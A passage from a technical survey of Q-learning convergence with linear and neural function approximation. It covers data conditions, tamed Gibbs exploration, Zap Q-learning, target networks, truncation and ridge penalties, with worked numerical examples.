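Palenicek and colleagues also raised C51's update-to-data ratio from 0.25 to 12. Without normalisation, or with layer normalisation alone, scores stopped improving at a ratio of about 2 and fell beyond 4. The best agents combined batch normalisation with weight normalisation, here rescaling the weights to a fixed length. Their average score over training rose from 1.3 times that of the standard C51 agent at a ratio of 0.25 to 11.5 times at a ratio of 8, and stayed there at 12. Unlike the agents without weight normalisation, they also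 used a decaying learning rate, so the gain may not come from weight normalisation alone. The study measured scores, not the size of the estimates, so the falling scores at high ratios may have causes other than divergence.

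## What has been proved when the features are fixed?

For linear Q-learning, theorists have proved that the weights stay bounded if the agent collects data in a suitable way, and that they converge under conditions that few problems meet. Training only the final layer of a network is a form of linear Q-learning, because the output is a weighted sum of fixed features. A convergence theorem for all networks would therefore cover linear Q-learning, so a counterexample with fixed features rules out such a theorem. Positive results for linear Q-learning do not transfer to networks as easily, because an ordinary network's features change during training.

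### A condition on the data

Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave an early condition for convergence. The agent follows an oblivious policy, one that does not depend on the weights, and the policy tries every action. Write φ(s,a) for the features of a pair, and let C be the average of φφᵀ over the data. Let C*(θ) be the same average over the same states, but with the greedy action for θ in place of the action the agent took. In the corrected version of the paper, the condition is that some η > 0 satisfies, for every θ,

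C ≥ 2(1 + η)γ² C*(θ)

The matrix inequality means that vᵀCv is at least 2(1 + η)γ² vᵀC*(θ)v for every vector v. Every function the features can represent must therefore have a mean square on the actions in the data that is more than 2γ² times its mean square on the greedy actions.

The proof compares two paths of the mean dynamics that start from different weights. Let v be the difference between their weights at any time. The predictions pull the paths together at a rate proportional to vᵀCv, while the targets may push them apart. At each next state, the two maxima differ by at most the value of |vᵀφ| at one of the two greedy actions. The mean square of this difference is therefore at most the sum of two terms of the form vᵀC*(θ)v, which explains the factor of 2. Under the condition, the pull is stronger, so all paths approach each other exponentially fast. With the usual step sizes, the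 weights converge with probability 1 to the only solution of the projected Bellman equation.

Liu and colleagues list this theorem among those that assume a nearly optimal data-collecting policy. The data must contain plenty of information about greedy actions, including the optimal ones, and this requirement becomes stricter as γ grows. Melo and colleagues explain that when γ is close to 1, the agent can safely generalise only to greedy policies near the one that collected the data.

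The condition can fail even when the data come from an optimal policy. If each state has only one action, every policy is optimal and C*(θ) equals C, so the condition requires 2γ² < 1, or γ below about 0.71. The same limit applies whenever all the actions in a state have feature vectors of equal length, as they do in a table. The two-state example with γ = 0.9 therefore doesn't meet the condition, although tabular Q-learning converges there.

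The on-policy method Sarsa is easier to analyse. Melo and colleagues prove that it converges when there are finitely many states and its exploration policy changes slowly enough as the weights change. This rules out the chattering mentioned at the start, but only for agents that keep exploring, because as exploration falls to zero, the policy changes too sharply with the weights for the theorem to apply.

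### One weight and an oblivious policy

Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, show how badly an oblivious policy can fail with a single weight. Let Q(s,a) = θψ(s,a), where the feature ψ is never negative. The greedy action has the largest feature if θ is positive and the smallest if θ is negative. The mean dynamics are therefore a straight line on each side of zero:

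dθ/dt = b + (γm_max − c)θ for θ > 0

dθ/dt = b + (γm_min − c)θ for θ < 0

Here b is the average of the reward times ψ(S,A), and c is the average of ψ(S,A)². The averages m_max and m_min multiply ψ(S,A) by the largest and smallest feature available in the next state. With stationary data, m_min cannot exceed c, so the slope for negative θ is always negative. The slope for positive θ can have either sign, which leads to three cases:

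- If γm_max < c, there is one solution, and it is stable.
- If γm_max > c and b < 0, there are two solutions. The negative one is stable and the positive one is unstable, and θ diverges if it starts above the positive one.
- If γm_max > c and b > 0, there is no solution, and θ grows without limit from every starting point.

Mehta and Meyn use costs, which are negative rewards. Their printed proposition reverses the signs of b for the last two outcomes, but their numerical example is consistent with the signs given here.

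One state with two actions is enough to produce all three cases. Suppose the features of actions 1 and 2 are 1 and 2, so the estimates are θ and 2θ, and the agent chooses each action with equal probability. Then c = 2.5, m_max = 3 and m_min = 1.5, and the slope for positive θ changes sign at γ = 5/6.

| γ | Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | dθ/dt, θ > 0 | dθ/dt, θ < 0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
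| 0.8 | 1 and 1 | 1.5 − 0.1θ | 1.5 − 1.3θ | θ goes to 15 from every start |
| 0.9 | −8 and 2 | −2 + 0.2θ | −2 − 1.15θ | θ goes to −1.74 from below 10 and diverges from above 10 |
| 0.9 | 1 and 1 | 1.5 + 0.2θ | 1.5 − 1.15θ | θ diverges from every start |

With γ = 0.8 the weight converges, but the estimates are 15 and 30, while the true value of both actions is 5.

With rewards of −8 and 2, the correct values are 10 and 20, and θ = 10 represents them exactly, but this is the unstable solution. An agent that starts slightly below it ends at θ = −1.74, where the greedy action is action 1. That agent collects −8 at every step, for a return of −80 instead of 20. So even when the features can represent Q*, Q-learning with an oblivious policy may not find it.

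### Why near-greedy data keep the weights bounded

In the one-state example, updates on the two actions push a large positive θ in opposite directions. With γ = 0.9, the target for both actions is 1.8θ plus the reward, which is above the prediction of θ for action 1 but below the prediction of 2θ for action 2. Action 2 is the greedy action, so an agent that mostly acts greedily mostly makes updates that shrink θ. For an ε-greedy agent, the slope is 0.6ε − 0.4, which is negative if ε is below two thirds.

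A similar argument works for any number of features. With the current policy held fixed, let q be the average of Q(S,A)² over the stationary data it produces. The predictions reduce half the squared length of θ at rate q. The non-reward part of the targets increases it at rate γ times the average of Q(S,A) maxₐ′ Q(S′,a′). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most √q times the root mean square of maxₐ′ Q(S′,a′).

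The next state S′ has the same distribution as S, and an ε-greedy agent takes the greedy action with probability at least 1 − ε. The mean square of the maximum is therefore at most q/(1 − ε), which gives

½ d‖θ‖²/dt ≤ −[1 − γ/√(1 − ε)] q + (reward term)

The bracket is positive if ε < 1 − γ², a bound of 19% for γ = 0.9 and about 2% for γ = 0.99. The reward term grows at most in proportion to ‖θ‖, while q grows in proportion to ‖θ‖² as long as exploration keeps the features linearly independent in the data. When θ is far from zero, q therefore exceeds the reward term and the weights shrink.

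This calculation does not yet prove that the algorithm is stable, because the standard theorems need an expected update that changes smoothly with θ, which an ε-greedy policy does not give. Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, solves this with a smoother policy, the tamed Gibbs policy. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It computes κ_θ = κ/‖θ‖, where κ is a large constant. If ‖θ‖ is below 1, κ_θ stays at a moderate level instead of growing without limit.
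2. It draws an action with probability proportional to exp(κ_θ Q(s,a)).
3. With probability ε, it discards that action and draws one from a fixed distribution that ignores the estimates.

The "taming" is the division by ‖θ‖. Suppose a table holds estimates of 1,000 and 1,001 for two actions, and κ = 20. Without the division, the agent would choose the second action almost every time, and a change of about 0.1% in the estimates would reverse its preference. With the division, it chooses the second action 50.4% of the time. Once ‖θ‖ exceeds 1, the policy depends only on the direction of θ, so scaling up all the weights by the same factor doesn't change it.

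The argument works only if the agent is still close to greedy. Before the random exploration in step 3, the average estimate of its chosen action is at most ‖θ‖ ln(n)/κ below the maximum, where n is the number of actions. This gap is small relative to the size of the weights if κ is large.

Meyn proves that if ε is small enough and κ large enough, the weights eventually stay within a ball of fixed radius, with probability 1 and from any starting point. The theorem assumes that pure exploration gives a unique stationary distribution under which the features are linearly independent. It also requires

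ε < (1 − γ)² / [(1 − γ)² + γ²]

This limit is about 1.2% for γ = 0.9 and 0.01% for γ = 0.99. It is much stricter than 1 − γ² because Meyn bounds the targets' contribution more loosely.

The theorem also guarantees that the projected Bellman equation has at least one solution. Outside a large ball, the mean dynamics point inwards. They are continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem they must vanish somewhere inside.

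### How this fits with Baird's star

Baird's star does not contradict the theorem, because its data come from an oblivious policy. Once its estimates were high, a near-greedy agent would almost always take the solid action, so its data would be close to the on-policy case, where the star is stable.

Meyn simulated a version of the star with a reward of 10 in state 7 and an ε-greedy agent. With ε = 0.5, the estimates converged for γ = 0.95 but diverged for γ = 0.99. The second result is an example of Q-learning diverging with an ε-greedy agent, which nobody had found as of 2018. When ε was small enough, the estimates also converged for γ = 0.99. But as ε goes to zero, some eigenvalues of the linearised dynamics approach zero, which can make the estimates converge slowly and vary a lot between runs.

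### Bounded weights need not converge

Near-greedy data do not ensure that the agent finds the right solution, even with one weight. In the one-state example with rewards of −8 and 2 and ε = 0.01, the correct weight, θ = 10, is now stable, but so is a weight of about −72. An agent with a negative weight prefers action 1, so it rarely tries action 2 and gets little evidence that the weight is wrong.

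Mehta and Meyn prove that, under Meyn's assumptions, Q-learning with one weight converges with probability 1 to one of finitely many solutions. The proof does not extend to more weights. With two, the known theory allows the weights to follow a periodic orbit instead of converging, and with three or more they could behave in more complicated ways. Mehta and Meyn also construct a two-weight example that has two stable solutions even though its features can represent Q* exactly.

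Liu and colleagues add a rate to the boundedness result. They use the tamed Gibbs policy with small ε and large κ, and leave the Q-learning update unchanged. For step sizes proportional to 1/(t + t₀)^p, with p between 0.5 and 1, they prove that after some time

E‖θ_t‖² ≤ B₁ exp(−B₂(t + t₀)^(1−p)) ‖θ₀‖² + B₃

where B₁, B₂ and B₃ are constants. The first term shows that the influence of the starting weights fades quickly. B₃ never shrinks, so the theorem gives a rate of convergence to a bounded set, not to a point. In the one-state example, B₃ has to be large enough to allow for an agent that settles near −72. Weights that move around inside the set forever would also satisfy the bound. Their bound for a table, by contrast, shrinks to zero.

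### Two tests for an oblivious policy

An oblivious policy can still be safe for a particular problem. Two tests can establish this from the features, the data distribution and the transition probabilities. Both use a matrix for each deterministic policy π:

T_π = γΦᵀDP_πΦ − ΦᵀDΦ

where P_π contains the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next if π chooses the next action. Wherever π is the greedy policy, T_π is the Jacobian of the mean dynamics.

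*Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (Lim and Lee, 2025) proves that Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the only solution of the projected Bellman equation under two conditions. First, the samples must be independent draws from a fixed distribution that covers every state-action pair. Second, T_π must be diagonally dominant for every greedy policy that the weights can produce, meaning that the diagonal entry in each row is negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. The proof shows that the largest difference between any two paths of the mean dynamics keeps shrinking, much as it does in tabular Q-learning.

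Tabular Q-learning always satisfies this condition. Its features form the identity matrix, so in the row for a state-action pair that makes up a share d of the data, the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries equals −(1 − γ)d. Lim and Lee believe theirs is the first condition to cover both tabular and linear Q-learning with an oblivious policy.

Features that sort state-action pairs into groups also satisfy diagonal dominance, by the same calculation with the group's share in place of d. The two-state example with a shared weight is one such case, and there the estimates converged but the greedy policy was poor. Diagonal dominance therefore guarantees convergence but not a good policy, as Lim and Lee acknowledge.

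Other features often fail the diagonal dominance condition, which becomes harder to satisfy as the number of features grows because each additional feature adds an off-diagonal entry to every row. The guarantee also depends on the oblivious policy. In an example with one state and two actions, where both the data and the targets follow an ε-greedy policy, Lim and Lee find no solution, one solution or several, depending on ε. Diagonal dominance holds throughout, but the policy jumps as θ changes, so the expected update can jump over zero.

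Lee and Lim instead use the joint spectral radius, the measure of worst-case growth introduced earlier for tables. The expected update multiplies the difference between any two weight vectors by an average of the matrices I + αT_π. If the joint spectral radius of these matrices is below 1, no sequence of them can make the difference grow in the long run. The projected Bellman equation then has exactly one solution, and the expected update converges to it geometrically. With a constant step size and independent samples, noise keeps the estimates fluctuating around the solution.

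This second test can succeed where diagonal dominance fails, because it allows a difference to grow for a few steps before it shrinks. In most cases, a problem that passes the first test also passes the second. If every T_π is diagonally dominant and α is small enough, each matrix I + αT_π shrinks the largest entry of any vector, so the joint spectral radius is below 1.

A joint spectral radius above 1 does not prove that Q-learning diverges. Lee and Lim give an example with one state, no rewards and features of 1 and −2. With α = 0.9, the expected update multiplies a positive weight by 0.397 and a negative weight by −1.304. The joint spectral radius is 1.304 because it allows for multiplying by −1.304 at every step. But a negative weight becomes positive after one step and then shrinks to zero.

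Both tests take a lot of computation, because a problem with 100 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. Lee and Lim work through an example with three states, two actions and three features, which has only eight policies. Each of the eight matrices shrinks the Euclidean length of every vector by at least 3%, so there is no need to check products of the matrices. When the individual matrices don't settle the question, one has to check such products, and eight policies already give more than a billion products of length ten.

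### Zap Q-learning

Adithya Devraj and Sean Meyn introduced Zap Q-learning in 2017. It changes the update so that stability no longer depends on the eigenvalues of T_π. The agent keeps a running average Â of sampled Jacobians, φ(γφ′ − φ)ᵀ, where φ′ contains the features of the greedy action in the next state. It then changes θ by −αÂ⁻¹ times the usual Q-learning update. The step sizes for Â are much larger than those for θ, so Â can track the current Jacobian.

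Let f(θ) be the expected Q-learning update. Under Zap's mean dynamics, f(θ_t) = e^(−t) f(θ₀), so the expected update shrinks at the same rate in every direction. In the one-state example with rewards of −8 and 2, this makes both solutions stable, and Zap reaches the correct weight of 10 from any positive starting point.

The convergence theorem requires that ‖f(θ)‖ grows without limit as ‖θ‖ does, and that the Jacobian is always invertible. A weaker version allows a singular Jacobian if it never maps a nonzero f(θ) to zero. Meyn acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to verify all these assumptions for Q-learning. Mehta and Meyn report in 2026 that this is still true for linear features, although numerical results have been encouraging.

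The assumptions cannot hold for every problem, because the projected Bellman equation sometimes has no solution. In the one-state example with γ = 0.9 and both rewards equal to 1, Zap's mean dynamics move the weight θ towards zero from both sides. The weight stays bounded, but zero does not solve the equation, because the expected Q-learning update there is 1.5.

### Assumptions and conclusions

If the projected Bellman equation has only one solution and the features can represent Q*, that solution is Q*. If either condition fails, none of the results below guarantees convergence to Q*.

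| Result | Data-collecting policy | Main assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | Oblivious | Mean squares in the data exceed those for every greedy policy by a factor above 2γ² | Weights converge to the only solution |
| Mehta and Meyn, one weight | Oblivious | Feature is never negative | One stable solution, two solutions with divergence from some starts, or no solution |
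| Meyn | Tamed Gibbs | Small ε, large κ, independent features | Weights stay bounded and a solution exists |
| Liu and colleagues | Tamed Gibbs | Small ε, large κ, suitable step sizes | Expected squared weights approach a bounded set at a known rate |
| Mehta and Meyn, one weight | Tamed Gibbs | Same as for Meyn | Weight converges to one of finitely many solutions |
| Lim and Lee | Oblivious, independent samples | Diagonal dominance for every greedy policy | Weights converge to the only solution |
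| Lee and Lim | Oblivious, independent samples | Joint spectral radius below 1 | Expected update converges geometrically to the only solution |
| Zap Q-learning | Oblivious | Growth and invertibility conditions, unverified for linear Q-learning | Weights converge to a solution |

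## Do target networks and regularisation restore convergence?

The guarantees for linear Q-learning so far restrict the data or the features, but practitioners usually change the algorithm instead. They compute the targets from a delayed copy of the network, called a target network, and often add a penalty on large weights. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer, 2026) describes target networks as still the standard choice in value-based deep reinforcement learning. A target network alone makes some divergent problems converge, leaves others divergent, and makes a few stable ones diverge. A strong enough penalty stabilises the expected updates of linear Q-learning, but the resulting solution can be worse than estimating zero everywhere.

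### A frozen target turns each phase into regression

Suppose the program keeps the copy θ⁻ fixed for m updates and then overwrites it with θ. During this phase the targets do not depend on θ, so each update is a true gradient step on the average squared distance to fixed targets. This is ordinary regression. With linear features, the loss has a single minimum θ̂, and the function Φθ̂ is ΠTQ for the frozen Q. Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, shows that m expected updates lead to

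θ_m = θ̂ + (I − αC)ᵐ (θ⁻ − θ̂)

where C is again the average of φφᵀ over the data. If α is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of C, the second term vanishes as m grows. A phase of one update is direct Q-learning. A very long phase is one round of approximate value iteration, which repeatedly replaces Q with ΠTQ. As Kang points out, a target network changes the method but not the solutions, which are still those of the projected Bellman equation.

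In tabular Q-learning, freezing the target only slows learning. If the program updates all entries together, then by Lee's formula each phase of m updates with a frozen target multiplies the largest error by at most γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)ᵐ. For γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and m = 10, this is 0.935, compared with 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, for ten updates without freezing.

The effect is easy to calculate for one weight, one action per state and zero rewards. Let v be the factor by which a full fit multiplies θ, and let f be the fraction of the distance to the full fit that a phase covers. Each phase then multiplies θ by

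1 + f(v − 1)

In the two-state example with features 1 and 2, equal data and γ = 0.99, v is 1.188. The factor exceeds 1 for every positive f, so θ diverges no matter how long the target stays frozen.

### A long freeze can cause divergence

In Lee and Lim's example, v is negative. The two states have features 1 and −10, and both lead to state 2. All rewards are zero, γ = 0.9, and state 1 supplies 99% of the data.

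Start from θ = 1. The estimates are 1 and −10, so the target for both states is 0.9 × (−10) = −9. A full fit minimises

0.99(θ + 9)² + 0.01(−10θ + 9)²

which gives 1.99θ = −8.01, or θ = −4.03. The fit largely ignores state 2, where the estimate is now 40.3 instead of −9. But state 2 supplies all the targets in the next round, and the next fit gives θ = 16.2.

A direct update with α = 0.1 starts with the same targets. The errors are −10 in state 1 and +1 in state 2, so the expected change in θ is

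0.1 × [0.99 × (−10) × 1 + 0.01 × 1 × (−10)] = −1

and θ reaches the solution, zero, in one step. Longer phases go past it:

| Updates per phase | Distance to the full fit covered | Factor multiplying θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9% | 0 |
| 2 | 35.8% | −0.80 |
| 3 | 48.6% | −1.44 |
| 10 | 89.1% | −3.48 |
| Very many | 100% | −4.03 |

The weight converges only if a phase covers less than 39.8% of the distance. This allows at most two updates per phase with α = 0.1 and at most 25 with α = 0.01.

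Many algorithms use soft updates instead, which set θ⁻ to (1 − β)θ⁻ + βθ after every step. In this example with α = 0.1, soft updates converge whenever 0 < β ≤ 1. If β is small, θ has time to fit the current targets, but θ⁻ moves only a fraction β of the way towards that fit, which damps the oscillation. Soft updates cannot help when v is above 1, because they still move θ⁻ in the wrong direction, only in smaller steps.

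### When the step size is the only problem

Lee and Lim's converse example has one state, one action, no reward and a feature of 10. The data are on-policy, and the single weight is a table entry on a different scale. With γ = 0.9, value iteration multiplies θ by 0.9 each round and converges. Direct Q-learning with α = 0.5 diverges. If θ = 1, the estimate is 10 and the target is 9. Multiplying the error of −1 by the feature and the step size gives a change of −5, so θ becomes −4.

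The example shows that value iteration can converge when direct Q-learning with a particular step size does not, but it does not show that a target network would help. A direct update multiplies θ by 1 − 10α, so Q-learning converges for every step size α below 0.2. With a frozen target, each regression step multiplies the distance to the regression's minimum by 1 − 100α, so the regression converges only for α below 0.02. With α = 0.1, direct Q-learning reaches zero in one step, whereas a phase of two updates with a frozen target multiplies θ by 9.

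### When a long freeze helps

On Baird's star, the estimates converge if they are fitted fully to each frozen target before it is updated, because the features can match any targets. Partial fits also converge if the target stays frozen long enough. With γ = 0.99, α = 0.01 and exact sweeps over all seven states, the estimates converge if the target is frozen for at least 77 sweeps at a time and diverge if it is frozen for fewer.

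Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2023), in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, prove a general version for control, the problem of finding an optimal policy. Q-learning with a target network approaches Q* if there are as many independent features as state-action pairs and the data-collecting policy keeps visiting every pair. It needs on the order of 1/e² samples, up to logarithmic factors, to reach an expected error of e.

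Lee also describes a 2024 proof by Che and colleagues, mainly for value estimation, that a target network can stabilise off-policy bootstrapping in over-parameterised linear models under additional structural assumptions. Some such assumption is necessary because a model can fit every recorded target and still diverge. In the two-state example with features 1 and 2 and data only from state 1, the weight θ can fit the one target exactly, but each full fit multiplies θ by 2γ.

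### What the theorems on update periods assume

Lee proves two results for control with linear features and expected updates, both assuming that α is small enough for the regression to converge. They use the joint spectral radius from the previous section, applied here to the matrices of value iteration. If this radius is below 1, every sufficiently long phase leads to the exact solution of the projected Bellman equation, and so does every sufficiently small positive β in soft updates. For phases of intermediate length, the radius can still be 1 or more, even if it is below 1 for both direct Q-learning and value iteration. In Lee and Lim's first example, soft updates converge although the radius for value iteration is 4.03, so a radius below 1 is not necessary for convergence.

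Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, study value estimation for a fixed policy with off-policy data and nonlinear functions. They find that a fixed update period does not affect long-run stability if the step sizes shrink to zero. Smaller step sizes require longer phases, so any fixed period eventually becomes too short. On Baird's star, a phase must last about 765 sweeps with α = 0.001, ten times as long as with α = 0.01.

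A target network can help if the step size does not shrink to zero. Fellows and colleagues compare two matrices, each averaged along the line from the current parameters to a fixed point. H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the frozen regression loss, and J measures how much the update changes when the target parameters move. If the regression is fitted fully before each target update, the parameters contract toward the fixed point when the norm of H⁻¹J is always below 1. This condition can hold even if the ordinary update is unstable, because H⁻¹J depends on how J compares with H in each direction. With one weight and linear features, H⁻¹J is v, so the two-state example does not meet the condition.

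van der Werf, Rozada and Marques (2026), in *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping*, prove a result for value estimation with any update period. Suppose one update with a frozen target multiplies the distance between two parameter vectors by at most q, and moving the target parameters by one unit changes the result by at most L. Without noise, the parameters converge for every period if

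L < 1 − q

With independent samples and a slightly stricter condition, the error falls geometrically to a noise floor. Longer phases reduce the error more per phase but do not lower the bound on the floor. In Lee and Lim's first example, q and L are both 0.801, so the condition fails. It could not hold there, because learning diverges when each phase has three updates.

The theorem allows nonlinear functions, but van der Werf and colleagues assume the contraction and do not prove it for any network. An ordinary network can hardly satisfy this assumption for all parameters, because swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the output unchanged and so turns one solution of the regression into another. A contraction has only one fixed point, and all interchangeable units would have to be identical there. The assumption can hold at best in a region around one solution.

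### Truncation bounds the estimates

Chen and colleagues show that a target network alone does not guarantee convergence for control when there are fewer features than state-action pairs. In their example, action 1 always leads to state 1 and action 2 always leads to state 2. The rewards for the four state-action pairs are 1, 2, 2 and 4, and the single feature takes the same values. If the pairs appear equally often in the data, fitting the weight θ fully to a fixed target network changes a positive θ to 1 + 1.2γθ, so θ diverges if γ is above 5/6.

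Their remedy is truncation, which means clipping each estimate from the target network to the largest value the rewards allow before using it. This keeps the targets in a bounded range, so the largest misfit δ of each fit is also bounded, and the earlier error bound of δ/(1 − γ) then rules out divergence.

For γ = 0.9, no value in the example can exceed 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. With clipping at 40, the weight converges to 12.3:

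| State and action | Clipped estimate | Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 1, action 1 | 12.3 | 35.2 |
| 1, action 2 | 24.6 | 38.0 |
| 2, action 1 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| 2, action 2 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

The greedy policy is optimal, but one estimate is wrong by 22.9. Chen and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that the final error is at most 230, because its δ, the worst misfit for any function the target network could produce, is 23.0 here. An estimate of zero everywhere would be wrong by at most 40.

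The theorem holds for linear features and any fixed data-collecting policy that tries every action and keeps reaching every state without a periodic pattern. With a table, δ is zero, so the expected error can be made as small as desired. The theorem does not directly cover DQN, which clips the whole temporal-difference error instead of the next-state estimate.

Clipping also does not guarantee that the estimates converge to a point. In Lee and Lim's first example, an agent that knew only that rewards lie between −1 and 1 would clip at 10. With this clipping and full fits, θ goes from 1 to −4.03, then alternates between 4.03 and −4.03 forever.

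### A ridge penalty creates a solution and moves it

A ridge penalty adds η‖θ‖²/2 to the loss, which subtracts ηθ from the expected update. If η is large enough, this pull towards zero outweighs any growth that bootstrapping can cause. Any two paths of the mean dynamics then move closer together, so there is exactly one equilibrium.

The one-state example from the previous section had no solution when γ = 0.9 and both rewards were 1. Its features are 1 and 2, and both true values are 10. With the penalty, the mean dynamics for positive θ are

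dθ/dt = 1.5 + (0.2 − η)θ

If the penalty η is 0.2 or less, θ still grows without limit. If η is larger, there is one solution, θ = 1.5/(η − 0.2). A penalty of 0.21 gives estimates of 150 and 300, a penalty of 0.45 gives 6 and 12, and a penalty of 2 gives 0.8 and 1.7. The best possible estimates with this feature are 6 and 12, but finding the penalty that produces them requires knowing the true values.

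*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) combines the penalty with soft target updates on two timescales. The step sizes for the target copy shrink faster than those for the main weights, so the main weights can complete a ridge regression while the copy hardly moves. One projection keeps the copy inside a large ball, and another does the same for the main weights before they are averaged into the copy.

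Zhang and colleagues' proof for value estimation relies on the regression being a contraction. Ridge regression multiplies each component of the targets by σ/(σ² + η), where σ is the corresponding singular value of the weighted features. This ratio is at most 1/(2√η), so a large penalty limits how strongly the fitted weights respond to the target network. If the norm of the feature matrix is small enough relative to √η, the weights converge with probability 1 to the unique solution of the penalised equation. They also prove convergence for linear Q-learning, where the policy that collects the data may change during training.

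The required penalty can be severe. For a table with γ = 0.9, their condition for value estimation implies that η must exceed γ²/4, or about 0.2. At the solution, the penalty divides the reward and discount factor of a pair with share d of the data by 1 + η/d. With four equally common pairs, the effective discount factor is at most 0.9/1.81, or about 0.5. If every reward is 1, the estimates are at most 1.1 instead of 10. Chen and colleagues criticise the method because it does not reach Q* even with a table.

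Zhang and colleagues note that shrinking the features can satisfy their condition. But halving the features doubles the weights needed to produce the same estimates, so the same penalty is four times as strong.

| Result | Problem and function class | Added to the update | Main assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Control, linear | Periodic or soft target updates | Joint spectral radius of value iteration below 1 | Expected updates converge to the exact projected solution |
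| Chen and colleagues | Control, linear | Periodic target, truncation | Fixed policy that keeps visiting all pairs | Expected error falls to a bound set by the misfit |
| Zhang and colleagues | Value estimation and control, linear | Slow target, two projections, ridge penalty | Penalty large relative to the features | Weights converge to a penalised solution |
| Che and colleagues | Mainly value estimation, linear | Target network | Over-parameterised model and structural assumptions | Off-policy bootstrapping is stable |
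| Fellows and colleagues | Value estimation, nonlinear | Periodic target, usually a penalty | Well-conditioned Jacobians, suitable step size and period | Parameters converge to a fixed point, up to noise |
| van der Werf and colleagues | Value estimation, linear or nonlinear | Periodic target | L < 1 − q, with a margin for noise | Error falls geometrically to a noise floor |

### When the penalty makes the error large

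*The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning* (Manek and Kolter, 2022) shows that increasing the ridge penalty can make the weights larger when learning uses bootstrapping, although it makes them smaller in supervised learning.

Their example estimates the values of three states. From every state, the process moves to state 3 with probability 1/2 and to each of the other states with probability 1/4. Two features can represent the true values almost exactly, and γ = 0.99. State 3 supplies 90% of the data instead of the 50% it would supply on-policy. Solving the penalised equation for several values of η gives these estimates:

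| η | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 1.30 | 2.49 | 1.28 |
| 0.05 | 6.44 | 8.60 | 5.43 |
| 0.1 | −2.68 | −2.77 | −2.07 |
| 1 | −0.14 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| True value | 1.00 | 2.20 | 1.05 |

The penalised equation is (A + ηI)θ = b, where A is the matrix of the unpenalised problem. Here A has an eigenvalue of about −0.0634. A penalty η close to 0.0634 brings the corresponding eigenvalue of A + ηI close to zero, so the solution becomes arbitrarily large.

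The solution at η = 0 is accurate, but the negative eigenvalue makes semi-gradient updates move away from it. Freezing the target does not prevent this, regardless of how many updates the freeze lasts. The updates become stable only when η exceeds 0.0634, where every solution has the wrong sign in all three states. A stronger penalty shrinks the estimates, but they are always worse than estimating zero in every state.

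For another data distribution, Manek and Kolter find that no value of the penalty coefficient η, including zero, gives a smaller error than estimating zero everywhere. Zhang and colleagues' error bound still holds for this example, but it is thousands of times larger than the error of the zero estimate. Manek and Kolter also give three data distributions and show that no single η works well for all three. This matters when an agent's data change during training but η stays fixed.

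Neural networks trained on a nine-state version of the process did no better than an estimate of zero for some data distributions, and small regularisation penalties could increase their error. The problem is therefore not limited to fixed features, but the experiment does not measure how often it occurs in larger tasks.

Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* that a target network acts as an implicit regulariser that is hard to adjust. They replace it with an explicit penalty on the difference between the network's current outputs and those of a delayed copy, and report better performance and sample efficiency. Unlike the previous kind of penalty, this one does not move the equilibria, because it is zero when the network and its copy agree. But it cannot stabilise every problem. In the two-state example with v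 = 1.188, giving this penalty the same weight as the original loss makes each fully trained phase multiply θ by 1.23.

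## Can Q-learning settle on a wrong solution?

Q-learning can converge to a wrong solution even when its features represent Q* exactly, its weights stay bounded and nearly all its data come from its own greedy policy. It can also keep switching between policies forever without diverging. Both failures occur in problems with only a few states.

### What "local" means for Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning has no objective to optimise, so a wrong solution it settles on can only be a stable equilibrium, although researchers sometimes call it a local optimum. In that phrase, "local" refers only to the set of starting points from which Q-learning reaches the solution.

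Q-learning does not descend a stated loss, which matters when there are several solutions. A method that does can also stop at a poor local minimum, but its minima can be compared by their loss. Q-learning has no such measure for comparing two stable equilibria, and the agent's own errors may be zero at both.

### A wrong solution that fits its own data

The two-weight example by Mehta and Meyn has two states, two actions and γ = 0.75. It uses costs instead of rewards, so the greedy action is the one with the lowest estimate. The first of its two features is Q*, so the weights (1, 0) are exactly right. The second is the optimal Q-function for a different set of costs, called the decoy costs here.

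| State and action | True cost | Decoy cost | Feature 1 (Q*) | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, action 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.94 | 6.56 |
| 0, action 1 | 1.03 | 4.49 | 2.92 | 8.57 |
| 1, action 0 | 2.34 | 0.83 | 4.41 | 5.41 |
| 1, action 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.92 | 3.68 |

(Mehta and Meyn print 3.56 in place of 6.56, but only 6.56 satisfies the Bellman equation for the decoy costs.)

The optimal policy takes action 1 in both states. With the weights (0, 1), the estimates equal feature 2, and the greedy policy takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1. A greedy agent visits only those two state-action pairs, and the true and decoy costs are the same for both. Its estimates for them are therefore correct for the policy it follows, and the expected temporal-difference error is zero. But the policy is poor, with a cost of 6.56 from state 0 and 3.68 from state 1, compared with 2.92 and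 1.92 for the optimal policy.

This solution is stable because small changes to the weights do not change the greedy policy. Near (0, 1), Q-learning estimates the value of one fixed policy from data generated by that policy, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem guarantees convergence for that problem. (1, 0) is stable for the same reason. Mehta and Meyn prove that both solutions persist under the tamed Gibbs policy if it is close enough to greedy, although the wrong one shifts slightly.

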